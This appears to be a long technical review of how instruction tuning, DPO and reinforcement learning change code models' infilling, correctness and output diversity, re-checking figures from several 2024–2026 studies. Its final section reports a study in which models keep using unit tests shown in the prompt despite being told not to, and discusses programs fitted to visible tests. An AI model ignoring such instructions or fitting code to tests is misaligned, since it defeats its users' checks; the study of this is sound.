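To see how often this happened, Chang and colleagues drew samples of 50 failures for the 7B Qwen and 6.7B DeepSeek models on each test, and two of the researchers sorted them by hand. Some outputs contained extra code, prose or leftover marker tokens, and the rest were wrong or incomplete programs. On HumanEval Infilling, extra code accounted for 10 percent of the base Qwen model's failures and 48 percent of the tuned model's.

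Multiplying these shares by each model's failure rate gives an estimate of the share of all test problems on which the model had each kind of failure.

| Model and test | Solved | Failed with stray output | Failed with wrong or incomplete code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, HumanEval Infilling | 71% → 62% | 3% → 18% | 23% → 20% |
| Qwen 7B, SAFIM | 48% → 46% | 11% → 16% | 41% → 38% |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, SAFIM | 60% → 24% | 4% → 44% | 36% → 32% |
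| Qwen 7B, ClassEval completion | 36% → 58% | 37% → 23% | 27% → 18% |
| Qwen 7B, BigCodeBench completion | 40% → 47% | 2% → 3% | 58% → 50% |

With only 50 failures per sample, these estimates could easily be off by five points, and by ten for the tuned DeepSeek model. The base model's figures in the first row fall short of 100 percent because the published categories cover only 90 percent of its failures. Even so, the infilling rows show that stray output increased by at least as much as the score fell, while wrong code became no more common. DeepSeek's large drop on SAFIM appears to come almost entirely from answers that contained extra output.

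Format also explains part of the gain on ClassEval completion, where the base Qwen model often wrote irrelevant text and the tuned model did so much less often. The gain on BigCodeBench looks like better programming, because almost all the failures were wrong programs both before and after tuning, and there were fewer of them after.

The reviewers put each failure into only one category, but an answer with stray text may also contain a bug. Even a larger sample would therefore not show how many of the 44 percent would have passed with the stray text removed.

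On ClassEval infilling, the Qwen 7B score fell by 5 points, and most of the sampled failures were in the wrong-code category. These results are hard to interpret because the test accepts only the original line. If the programmer wrote `if not xs:` and the model writes `if len(xs) == 0:`, the model fails. Tuning may have made Qwen worse at these lines, or it may have made Qwen more likely to write them in a different but equally good way.

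### What happens when the output is trimmed or the model learns the format

Test designers have long dealt with stray output by cutting it off. *Evaluation of LLMs on Syntax-Aware Code Fill-in-the-Middle Tasks* (2024), which introduced SAFIM, describes a procedure for missing blocks that repeatedly deletes the last line of an answer until the rest fits the structure of the surrounding program. The main concern was models without instruction tuning, which often fail to stop at the right point. *Planning-Aware Code Infilling via Horizon-Length Prediction* (2024) objects that such rules require information about what kind of code is missing, which an editor does not have, and that existing models score significantly lower without them. Stray output is a real failure for the programmer who receives it, but it is weak evidence about whether the model can still fill the gap correctly.

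Ahmad, Majumdar and Ginsburg (2025), in *From Output to Evaluation*, came closer to testing that. They asked the tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models to fill gaps through ordinary chat requests that told them to leave out explanations. The 7B model filled 47.1 percent of single-line gaps in HumanEval Infilling. Keeping only the first real line of code in each answer raised this to 53.3 percent. The recovery is small, but the rule is crude, since it keeps the wrong line if the model begins by repeating the code before the gap.

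After 5,000 steps of finetuning on about a million gap-filling examples in the same chat format, the model now filled 91.6 percent of the gaps correctly without trimming. Trimming lowered its score to 88.7 percent because some of the longer answers were right. In one problem, the missing line looped over the digits of a number's absolute value. The model instead wrote several lines that removed any minus sign and then looped over the digits, which also worked.

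The more informative comparison is with the base model, which reached 89.3 percent on single-line gaps after Ahmad and colleagues gave it the same finetuning. After finetuning, the instruction-tuned model scored slightly higher than the base model at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, averaged over the test's three kinds of gap. If instruction tuning had removed much of the models' infilling ability, the tuned models should have scored lower. But finetuning on a million examples could have restored whatever ability they had lost. Scores from early in the finetuning would separate these two explanations better than final scores.

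The difference between layouts supports the same conclusion. The tuned 7B model filled 47 percent of single-line gaps through chat requests and 62 percent in Chang and colleagues' experiment, which used the marker tokens. Some of that difference may come from scoring, because the two teams processed the outputs differently.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion*, also attribute weaker infilling to the habit of writing complete, assistant-style answers, which leads models to repeat the code after the gap or add unrelated code. They taught base models to follow instructions placed inside the infilling layout without making ordinary infilling worse, so learning to follow instructions evidently does not have to weaken infilling.

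This evidence suggests that most of the measured infilling loss occurred because tuning suppressed the models' infilling ability rather than removing it. The word "tax" is also slightly misleading, since much of the loss came from what the models wrote around the code.

### Twelve points along the way

The released models don't show which part of the tuning caused the changes, so Chang and colleagues tuned the 7B Qwen base model themselves, using the public data used to train an earlier model, Magicoder. They tuned first on up to 75,000 examples that a language model had written from open-source code, then on up to 110,000 examples of a more elaborate kind. They tested the model at seven points in the first stage and five in the second.

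The model learned to follow instructions very quickly. It solved 81.7 percent of HumanEval problems in chat format after training on 5 percent of the first data set, and the same share after training on all of both data sets. But its scores on questions about data science libraries stayed below 16 percent throughout the first stage and rose to 38 percent by the end of the second.

Infilling scores fell much less than in the released tuned model. HumanEval Infilling ended at 70.1 percent, against 71.0 at the start and 61.9 for the tuned model that Qwen's developers released. ClassEval infilling was below the base model's score at all twelve measurements, but never by more than 3 percentage points. SAFIM swung widely, from 50.5 percent at one measurement to 37.4 at the next, then up to 50.9 two measurements later. The test has more than 17,000 problems, so chance in the choice of problems cannot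 explain these swings. They must come from the training itself or from changes in how the model formatted its answers, and a single before-and-after comparison would have missed them.

Scores on the two completion tests moved in opposite directions. The ClassEval completion score rose from 35.9 to 50.5 percent after the first 5 percent of the data and finished at 59.3. The BigCodeBench score was below the base model's at every point and finished at 27.9 percent, down from 39.7. The released tuned model, built from the same base model, had risen to 46.5 percent on that test. So instruction tuning can raise or lower the same model's score on the same test, depending on the data and the rest of the training recipe.

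Averaging the two tests hides this, and the study's average is also wrong. Chang and colleagues report that completion improved by 6.9 percent after the first stage and 2.7 percent after the second, both relative to a base average of 43.0. But the two base scores average 37.8, so the improvements are about 22 and 17 percent.

The study is dated 2026, but the models it tested are from 2024 or earlier and have at most 33 billion parameters. At least one newer model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, was also trained on infilling inside chat messages, which would narrow the layout mismatch that seems to have hurt the older models. The size of the losses in the table can't be used to estimate losses in the strongest models of late 2026.

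### Preference tuning from two starting points

In *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) asked whether prior instruction tuning changes the effect of preference tuning. They used five models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version tuned by its developers.

The researchers built each model's training pairs from its own solutions. The model wrote several solutions to a programming task, and the researchers ran them and paired one that passed the tests (the better response) with one that failed (the worse). They made a second set of pairs for style, covering qualities such as readability, efficiency and explanation. They first trained each model on the better responses alone, then used either DPO or BoNBoN. BoNBoN trains a model to imitate the best of several sampled answers while contrasting it with the worst.

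The table shows scores before any of this training and after DPO. HumanEval scores are percentages. The style scores are ratings out of 10 by another language model, GPT-3.5.

| Model | HumanEval, from base | HumanEval, from tuned | Style, from base | Style, from tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 37.2 → 53.0 | 61.0 → 56.1 | 0.03 → 0.03 | 5.42 → 6.53 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 72.0 → 73.8 | 85.4 → 85.4 | 1.27 → 1.42 | 7.59 → 7.58 |
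| CodeLlama 7B | 3.0 → 1.8 | 39.0 → 37.2 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 33.5 → 34.1 | 66.5 → 66.5 | 0.19 → 0.18 | 3.35 → 3.32 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 46.3 → 43.9 | 72.0 → 73.2 | 1.15 → 1.36 | 6.19 → 6.20 |

Only the Llama 3 base model improved much in correctness, and most of its gain came before preference tuning, when training on the better responses brought it to 47.0 percent. The already tuned Llama got worse at both steps. Sivapiran and Uddin conclude that base models have more room to improve but remain behind the developers' tuned versions. All five do remain behind on HumanEval, but some overtake the tuned versions on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. The Llama base model reached 69.0 percent on MBPP after DPO, compared with 64.6 for the developers' tuned model, and CodeLlama reached 60.8 compared with 54.8.

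The relative changes that the study emphasises can be very misleading when scores are close to zero. The study describes a 40 percent drop in CodeLlama's correctness as a "catastrophic failure", but the score fell from 3.0 to 1.8 percent, or from five solved problems to three. Its most prominent success, a 75 percent gain in style for the same base model with BoNBoN, is a rise from 0.48 to 0.84 out of 10.

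These low scores probably have little to do with programming ability or style. The same CodeLlama base model that solved 3 percent of HumanEval solved 55.6 percent of MBPP, a gap that looks more like a problem with the prompt or with extracting the program from the answer. Sivapiran and Uddin define each style rating as a whole number from 1 to 10, so an average below 1 is possible only if many answers got a zero or no valid rating. Format failures seem to have affected these scores too, this time making base models look worse than they are and the improvements from tuning look larger.

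Excluding style scores below 2 leaves four models, all already tuned by their developers. Llama 3 gained more than a point, while the other three hardly changed. This is weak support for the study's advice to prioritise style because it improves more reliably than correctness.

### How often preference tuning helped

Sivapiran and Uddin report different figures for how often alignment improves correctness. In their summary, already tuned models improved on tests of correctness in 51 percent of cases, with an average gain of 4.9 percent. In their detailed results, the same kind of model improved in 15.8 percent of cases, got worse in 47.4 percent and didn't change in 36.8 percent. Elsewhere they put the success rate for correctness at 20 percent across both starting points.

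The second set of percentages matches 3, 9 and 7 cases out of 19, so it was probably calculated from a small selection of results, with minor changes counted as no change. A simpler count is possible with the full results, which cover twelve measures of correctness or speed, five models and two methods, making 120 comparisons for each starting point.

| Starting point | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
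| Base model | 71 | 10 | 39 |
| Developers' tuned model | 37 | 16 | 67 |

By this count, further training made an already tuned model worse more often than better. Many of the changes are tiny (a single HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 points), and the total depends heavily on the model. When training started from the tuned model, Llama 3 got worse in 22 of 24 comparisons, while Qwen improved in 12 and got worse in 7. Llama 3 improved in all 24 comparisons when training started from the base model.

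At least one row may contain errors. On EvoEval, a set of modified HumanEval problems in seven categories, the two versions of Llama 3 trained with BoNBoN have identical scores in five categories, although their scores were far apart before that training. Someone may have copied the figures from one column to the other. Correcting them would change a few of the 120 comparisons but not the overall pattern.

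The summary's 51 percent does not follow from the published scores if "improved" has its plain meaning, though it could still be right under some other way of counting.

### Style ratings that raised correctness

*CodeUltraFeedback* (2024) reports that training a model on a preference for readable code can also make its code more correct, even though nobody runs the programs before choosing between them. The researchers collected answers to 10,000 programming requests from a range of language models and had GPT-3.5 rate them on five preferences, including readability, efficiency and style. They then trained the already tuned CodeLlama model with 7 billion parameters in three ways: on about 100,000 requests answered by GPT-4, on 9,500 pairs of high-rated and low-rated answers using DPO, or on both in turn.

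| Training | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Rating by GPT-3.5 | Rating by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9 | 33.2 | 6.00 | 4.72 |
| GPT-4 answers | 51.2 | 45.6 | 6.51 | 5.84 |
| DPO on ratings | 42.3 | 35.8 | 7.15 | 5.08 |
| Both | 43.1 | 36.7 | 7.36 | 5.85 |

HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval but about 80 times as many tests. DPO alone improved on the starting model on both benchmarks, with a gain of 2.6 points, or about four problems, on HumanEval+.

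The results in the last row are less encouraging. Training on GPT-4's answers raised the HumanEval+ score by 12.4 points, and DPO then lowered it by 8.9. The researchers call this a slight reduction and point out that the final model still beats the original. Both may be true, but a developer who already had the model trained on GPT-4's answers would have lost most of its gain in correctness by applying DPO.

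How much the model's style improved in return depends on which judge rates it. After DPO, GPT-3.5's rating rose from 6.51 to 7.36, while GPT-4's barely changed, from 5.84 to 5.85. GPT-3.5 had also chosen the training pairs, so the model may partly have learned GPT-3.5's preferences. In a separate check on HumanEval+ solutions, GPT-3.5 gave similar ratings to programs that passed and programs that failed, while GPT-4 rated the passing programs clearly higher. The training pairs GPT-3.5 chose therefore probably did little to protect correctness.

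This makes it surprising that DPO alone raised correctness at all. Sivapiran and Uddin used the same tuned CodeLlama model and chose their pairs by running tests, but its HumanEval score fell from 39.0 to 37.2. One likely reason for the difference is that the better answers in *CodeUltraFeedback* came from many models, most of them rated above CodeLlama, so the pairs included examples of stronger programming as well as the style. Sivapiran and Uddin's CodeLlama could learn only from its own successes. The style ratings differ even more between the two studies. GPT-3.5 gave this model 6.00 out of 10 in one and 0.60 in the other, on tests with the same number of problems and the same five preferences, which is one more reason to distrust the very low scores.

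### How a preference pair can penalise correct code

DPO can push a model away from good code even when tests label the pairs correctly. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation*, say this happens because a working program and a broken one are often nearly identical. In their example, two programs check whether the difference between the areas of two squares is a prime number. They differ only in the line that computes the area, which is wrong in one of them.

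Call the shared beginning $p$, the correct and incorrect lines $m^+$ and $m^-$, and the shared ending $s$. The quantity that DPO tries to increase then splits into a part for the differing line and a part for the ending. The second part is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s\mid x,p,m^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid x,p,m^+)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s\mid x,p,m^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid x,p,m^-)}.$$

The model can increase this by making the ending less likely after the wrong line, even though the ending is correct and a programmer would still want it there. With enough varied data, the useful signal from the differing lines should outweigh the unwanted signal from the ending. But data sets with reliable tests are small, and the one Ren and colleagues used had 5,000 problems.

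Their remedy is to have the model write only the block that differs, as an infilling task, and to count only that block in the loss. They compared this method with ordinary DPO on already tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Ordinary DPO mostly helped or had no effect. On HumanEval, the smallest model rose from 70.7 to 74.4 percent, while the largest stayed at 88.4. Sivapiran and Uddin's Qwen model had also stayed the same. The new method did better than ordinary DPO on most tests. On LiveCodeBench, its hardest test, the smallest model scored 6.7 percent at the start, 10.8 with the new method, and 8.2 when the researchers put the shared ending back into the loss.

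The method requires a model that can still infill well, but Ren and colleagues warn that most models may struggle to do so after supervised tuning.

They also trained models with ordinary DPO on as many examples as their own method used, repeating the same pairs to reach that number. The smallest model's score on HumanEval fell to 66.5 percent, below its starting score. Its score on APPS, a collection of competition-style problems that had also supplied the training pairs, fell from 7.7 percent to 2.0 percent. Three passes over those pairs had improved both scores.

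## The range of solutions a tuned model produces

Two models can have the same pass rate even if one writes the same program every time and the other writes ten different ones. The difference matters to a user who asks for several attempts at a hard problem, because an attempt that repeats an earlier one adds nothing. It is also relevant to whether tuning suppresses useful patterns or removes them.

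### Wording, structure and algorithm

A function that checks a list for duplicates can return `len(set(xs)) < len(xs)`. Renaming `xs` to `items` changes only the wording. A loop that adds each element to a set and stops at the first repeat has a different structure but uses the same idea. Sorting the list and comparing neighbours is a different algorithm.

In *Is Functional Correctness Enough to Evaluate Code Language Models?*, Chon, Lee and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rate the similarity of pairs of programs on a scale built from such distinctions, from 1 for entirely different logic to 5 for an exact copy. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of StarCoder2 (15 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-Coder (6.7 billion). On the easiest problems in APPS, each tuned model's programs were about as similar to one another at temperature 0.8 as its base model's were at 0.2. These average similarity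 ratings include both correct and incorrect programs.

Automatic measures take less work. Researchers measure variety in wording by counting distinct short sequences of tokens. To measure variety in structure, they parse each program into a syntax tree and compare the subtrees of two programs. If the two have 12 subtrees between them and share 3, the distance is $1 - 3/12 = 0.75$. A third approach uses a neural network to turn each program into a vector, called an embedding, and measures how far apart the vectors are.

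The Vendi score converts such similarities into an effective number of different programs. Sixteen programs score 2 if they form two equal groups, with programs identical within each group and unrelated across groups. If fifteen are identical and one is unrelated, the score is only 1.26. Variety in algorithms is the hardest kind to measure, because a structural measure rates the two set-based duplicate checks as far apart and an embedding may respond to style.

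### Wrong answers and kinds of right answer

Suppose a base model writes sixteen programs for one problem. Twelve are wrong, each in its own way, and four are copies of one correct program. After tuning, the model writes the correct program all sixteen times. The number of different programs falls from thirteen to one, but the user has lost nothing of value. If the four correct programs had each used a different algorithm, the model would have lost three of those algorithms. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to compare the correct programs separately from the wrong ones.

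Pass@k reflects a different kind of spread, that of a model's successes across problems. On a test with two problems, a base model might solve each one 20 percent of the time. Its pass@1 is then 20 percent, and its pass@16 is $1 - 0.8^{16}$, or about 97 percent. A tuned model might always solve the first problem and never the second, so its pass@1 and pass@16 are both 50 percent. The tuned model is better for a user who wants one answer, but the base model has the higher pass@k from four attempts onward.

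In a real test, sixteen failures would not prove that the tuned model could no longer solve the second problem, because it might still succeed very rarely. Pass@k also does not measure whether the sixteen solutions to the first problem differ from one another.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

The developers of Olmo 3, an open model family, released checkpoints from every stage of tuning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used 13 of these checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, to find out at which stage variety in the outputs disappears. The Think models reason at length before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both went through supervised training, DPO and reinforcement learning. A third group, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

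The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, at a temperature of 0.6, and measured variety as the average distance between embeddings of the answers. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Task | Think: supervised, DPO, RL | Think: left | Instruct: supervised, DPO, RL | Instruct: left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 | −62, −4, +4 | 38% | −38, −23, −5 | 34% |
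| HumanEval | −73, −7, +9 | 28% | −73, −4, 0 | 23% |
| MBPP | −72, +1, +1 | 31% | −62, −13, −2 | 24% |
| CRUXEval | −60, −8, +6 | 38% | −9, −63, −3 | 26% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the two lines to training data. Think's supervised data came from two teacher models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. This fits the averages, where Instruct keeps more variety after supervised training and then loses more during DPO. But the two datasets also differ in other ways, and the Instruct line started from the Think model that had already had supervised training, so Instruct's score reflects an earlier loss of variety followed by a partial recovery.

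The contrast is much weaker for writing code. On HumanEval, the two lines lost the same share in supervised training, and on MBPP they differed by ten points. The large gap is on CRUXEval, where the model predicts what a program will output. Broader data seems to have done little for the variety of the programs that the models write.

The RL-Zero models kept 94 percent of the base model's variety on MBPP and slightly exceeded it on HumanEval. However, most of them had hardly improved, with pass@1 on MBPP between 24 and 25 percent, compared with 23.9 percent for the base model and 44.1 percent for Think. A model could therefore keep its variety on MBPP by changing very little.

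Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think models would give more varied answers without reasoning first. When the final model skipped the reasoning, its pass@1 on HumanEval fell from 87.7 to 55.6 percent, but its answers became more alike. They take this as evidence that the narrowing is in the weights rather than the answer format. Tuning could still have suppressed the variety without removing it, since the researchers tried only one change of format and no retraining.

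### How much of the loss is real narrowing

Much of the lost variety consisted of wrong programs. Karouzos and colleagues report that narrowing among correct programs accounts for 38 percent of the loss on MBPP and less than 10 percent on HumanEval. Their detailed results support the HumanEval figure but not the MBPP one. On MBPP, the average distance between all of a model's programs fell by 0.202 from the base model to Think, and the distance between correct programs fell by 0.132, which is 65 percent as much. For Instruct the share is 62 percent, which leaves 38 percent for the removal of wrong programs, so Karouzos and colleagues may have swapped the two shares in their text. If so, most of the loss on MBPP was narrowing among correct programs.

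The HumanEval figure has a different weakness. The base model's success rate there is 1.6 percent in one set of results and 18 percent in another, compared with 19 to 24 percent on MBPP. A model that can program at all should not score 1.6 percent on problems this easy, so many of its failures were probably formatting errors. If tuning removed those errors, that would count as lost variety even though the model had lost no way of solving a problem. In addition, 21 to 30 percent of HumanEval's text also appears in the supervised tuning datasets, compared with about 1 percent of MBPP's, and a model that has memorised a solution will tend to repeat it.

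Structural distances between correct programs are easier to interpret if the figures being compared come from the same benchmark. The paper's text compares Think's 0.53 on HumanEval with a figure of 0.89 from MBPP, which makes the narrowing look much larger than it was on HumanEval.

| Distance between correct programs | Base | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, structure | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
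| HumanEval, code embedding | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| MBPP, structure | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| MBPP, code embedding | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Tuning barely changed the structural variety of working programs on HumanEval, but on MBPP it reduced variety by a quarter in one model line and by more than a third in the other. Some of the base model's greater variety on MBPP may come from irrelevant code around a correct function. Base models tend to add such code, which also lowered their completion scores in Chang and colleagues' tests. The averages also cover different problems, because variety can be measured only where a model wrote at least two correct programs, and the base model did so less often.

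In both lines and on both benchmarks, DPO increased the structural variety of correct programs, and reinforcement learning then reduced it. In the Instruct line, however, variety measured by code embeddings clearly fell after DPO. Whether a stage of tuning appears to narrow code may therefore depend on how variety is measured.

### Reinforcement learning and the problems a model can solve

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concluded that current methods of reinforcement learning on tests make a model more reliable on problems it already solves sometimes, but don't let it solve problems it never solved before. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, mostly in mathematics, at values of $k$ (the number of attempts per problem) up to 1,024. The trained models solved more problems at $k = 1$, but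 the starting models caught up and overtook them as $k$ grew.

They report the same pattern for two code models trained with reinforcement learning. Coder-R1, which has 7 billion parameters, started from an instruction-tuned model and learned from 12,000 competition problems. DeepCoder, which has 14 billion parameters, started from a distilled model, meaning one trained on the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The code results therefore show what reinforcement learning did to models that had already been tuned, not to base models.

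Yue and colleagues list which problems each model solved at least once in a block of about 50 from LiveCodeBench. The starting model solved 23, and the trained model, Coder-R1, solved 20. Coder-R1 missed four problems that the starting model had solved and solved one that it had not. A four-to-one split could easily be chance, so this list is much weaker evidence than the full curves.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron*, found the opposite. They trained distilled models of 7 and 14 billion parameters first on mathematics and then on code, and both beat their starting models on LiveCodeBench at every $k$ they report up to 64. They also tested the smaller model on a newer set of problems with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, and it stayed about 10 points ahead of its starting model throughout.

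The long test is important because 64 attempts are too few to show that a model can't solve a problem. On the older set, the trained 7B model solved 30 problems that its starting model had failed 64 times. But a model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 53 percent chance of failing 64 times in a row. With 1,024 attempts, that chance falls to about 1 in 30,000, so a 10-point lead can't come from problems the starting model solves 1 percent of the time. The starting model may still be able to solve some of the problems it failed, but at much lower rates.

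### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The starting model can't fully explain the disagreement, because DeepCoder and the larger AceReason model were both trained from the same distilled model with 14 billion parameters, yet the two teams reached opposite conclusions about them. The benchmark doesn't explain it either, at least up to 64 attempts, since both teams used LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to early 2025.

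The quality of the training tests may matter more. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that some incorrect programs passed all the selected tests for DeepCoder's training problems. When they mixed problems with weak tests into their own data, accuracy on a separate test set suddenly dropped partway through training. In another run, they included problems whose tests might reject correct programs, and the model stopped improving early. They suggest that the faulty tests penalized correct algorithms, so the model stopped using them. Losing those algorithms would lower pass@k at large $k$, but they measured only average accuracy in these experiments.

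Training length could affect the result in either direction. Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

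By step 150, the model had made most of its gains on new problems and had lost almost no coverage. After that, pass@1 rose mainly on the training problems, while pass@256 fell faster. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes over the same 2,000 problems. This repetition, rather than reinforcement learning itself, may explain much of the later narrowing.

The AceReason models trained for longer, on about 49,000 mathematics problems and 8,520 coding problems. The researchers kept removing problems that the model had learned to solve, and in the last stage of code training they raised the temperature and the number of attempts. These choices direct training toward problems that the model rarely solves, and improving on those raises both pass@k and pass@1. Mathematics training alone also improved coding, raising the 7B model's score on the LiveCodeBench coding benchmark from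 37.6 to 44.4 percent.

Yue and colleagues tried a small penalty for moving away from the starting model and got about the same pass@1 but a much lower pass@128, so the penalty did not help preserve coverage. A penalty of this kind did preserve solution formats in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The AceReason runs used no penalty.

Pass rates published by Karouzos and colleagues in 2026 come close to testing the role of the starting point. They cover Olmo 3's Instruct and Think models before and after the last stage of tuning, which used the same kind of reinforcement learning for both. On MBPP, the Instruct model's pass@1 rose from 32.9 to 37.8 percent, while its pass@16 slipped from 53.6 to 53.2 percent. The Think model improved on both measures, from 40.6 to 44.1 percent and from 52.8 to 58.0 percent. The earlier stages of tuning thus seem to affect whether reinforcement learning widens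 coverage, although the dispute concerns far more than sixteen attempts.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* supports the same conclusion with controlled experiments, in which reinforcement learning reliably built new shortcuts only after suitable pretraining. Yue and colleagues were right that pass@1 can rise while coverage falls. The AceReason result shows that this loss of coverage is not inevitable in code, even for models of similar size.

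### When the task leaves the program open

In the tests described so far, all correct programs for a problem do the same thing. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) removed that constraint by reducing 108 competition problems to a description of the input and asking for any function that processes it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two valid programs were distinct if their outputs differed on at least one input.

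By this measure, Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters produced more distinct valid programs after tuning than before. Models trained with reinforcement learning also did better than models with supervised training alone, although their programs became less varied in wording and structure. Tuned models repeated themselves more, but far more of their programs ran, which outweighed the repetition.

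Among valid programs alone, the models trained with reinforcement learning produced more functional duplicates (programs that do the same thing) than the supervised models, but the difference in structural variety was small and no longer statistically significant. Much of the apparent loss of structural variety therefore came from the models writing fewer programs that crashed.

The pairwise formula that Shypula and colleagues adopted may exaggerate the overall gain because, as printed, it counts a valid program and an invalid one as different. A model that wrote sixteen copies of one valid program and sixteen programs that crashed would score 52 percent, even though it produced only one distinct valid program. Comparing only the valid programs avoids this problem.

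Their measure also can't distinguish between different algorithms for the same job. For example, all correct functions that check for duplicates return the same answers, so the measure would count them as one program. The finding is useful to someone who wants varied exercises or synthetic training data, but it provides little evidence about whether a tuned model can still meet one specification in several ways.

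### Comparison with human programmers

In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) measured the variety of algorithms more directly. They collected competition problems for which people had submitted many correct C++ programs, and used language models as judges to find two human solutions with different algorithms. They then sampled 50 programs from each of 24 models for each of 1,000 test problems, and computed a Vendi score for the correct ones.

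The human solutions scored 14.27 on average, and the best model, Gemini-flash-3.8, scored 4.84, about a third as much. Pooling the output of all 24 models raised the score only to 6.69. The models also tended to favour whichever of the two human approaches more people used.

The human score is too high to be a count of algorithms, since few competition problems can be solved with fourteen different ones. It is calculated with an embedding trained to reproduce language models' judgments of whether two solutions are similar. The embedding ranks a pair judged similar above a pair judged different about 73 percent of the time. It probably also picks up some personal style, which would raise the score of solutions by many different people relative to those from a single model.

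Asking for variety helped much more than raising the temperature. When Jangra and Muresan repeatedly told Gemma-4-31b to write a valid solution unlike its earlier ones, the model reached 70.5 percent of the human score on problems with at least 25 correct solutions each from the model and from humans. In a second test, they checked whether a set of ten programs included both of two chosen human approaches. When the two approaches belonged to different families of algorithm, the model covered both on 61 percent of problems, up from 28 percent, compared with 70 percent for ten other human solutions. When the approaches differed only in data structure, the model covered both on 23 percent of problems, up from 10 percent, compared with 80 percent for humans.

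The model could therefore produce many algorithms that it did not write by default, as would be expected if tuning had suppressed them. But DivAlgo compares models with people rather than with their own base versions, so it can't show that tuning caused the gap. A base model might also score well below people. It too would tend to favour the popular approach, which is probably more common in its training data.

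## Telling a model not to use information in its prompt

Jangra and Muresan got a model to produce more algorithms by asking for them. Programmers also use prompts to forbid things. For example, a user may want a coding assistant to disregard logs, old drafts or test cases it has read. Such an instruction can suppress a behaviour but not remove it, because it doesn't change the model's weights.

Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, studied a ban on using information in the prompt. They describe a conflict between pretraining, which encourages a model to use every available signal to succeed at a task, and alignment, which limits the signals it may use through finetuning or the prompt. They chose unit tests as the signal, the small automatic checks that decide whether a program passes.

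### Five prompts for 148 tasks

The researchers used the 148 tasks in the hard subset of BigCodeBench, with short descriptions of the kind a user might type. They gave each task to five models with five different prompts. The first prompt contained only the description. The second added all the tests, under the words "Here are the tests that will be used to evaluate your code". The third contained the same tests and the sentence "You must NOT use them to write your code". The last two repeated the second and third but showed only about half of the tests and hid the rest. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

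| Model | No tests | All tests | All tests, forbidden | Half the tests | Half the tests, forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 24.3 | 50.7 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 40.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 23.6 | 54.7 | 56.8 | 42.6 | 39.9 |
| OpenCoder 8B | 17.6 | 37.8 | 38.5 | 29.7 | 31.1 |
| Ministral 8B | 15.5 | 37.2 | 37.8 | 29.1 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 24.4 | 49.2 | 52.4 | 39.5 | 37.8 |

Seeing all the tests more than doubled every model's score, and forbidding their use made almost no difference. One task is worth 0.7 points, so Phi-4, a Microsoft model, solved only three more tasks when using the tests was forbidden than when it was permitted. Scores rose under the ban in five of the table's ten comparisons and fell in the other five. This looks like chance and gives little support to the study's suggestion that some models do better under a restriction.

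Including the tests in the prompt also did some harm. The 148 tasks have 854 tests in total. With all of them in the prompt, the models passed 213 to 230 tests that they had failed before, but failed 32 to 49 that they had passed.

When Phi-4 could see half of the tests its programs had to pass, it solved 63 tasks, compared with 35 when it saw none. A program that only returned the expected answers to the visible tests would usually fail the hidden ones, so most of the gain probably came from the visible tests making the task clearer.

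### What the ban changed in the code

A model could partly obey the ban and still pass as many tests, so Ben Sghaier and colleagues also measured how much the code changed, using CodeBLEU and churn. CodeBLEU scores how similar two programs are by comparing short token sequences, syntax and the way values pass between variables. Churn is the number of lines added and removed to turn one program into the other.

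By both measures, the ban moved some models back toward the code they wrote without tests. On a scale of 0 to 100, Phi-4's programs scored 50 for similarity to its no-tests versions when it was allowed to use all the tests, and 64 when it was not. Ministral's programs shifted about as much, Qwen's shifted less, and OpenCoder's hardly changed. GPT-5 nano showed no significant change. The researchers take the large shifts in Phi-4 and Ministral as a sign that the two follow instructions better.

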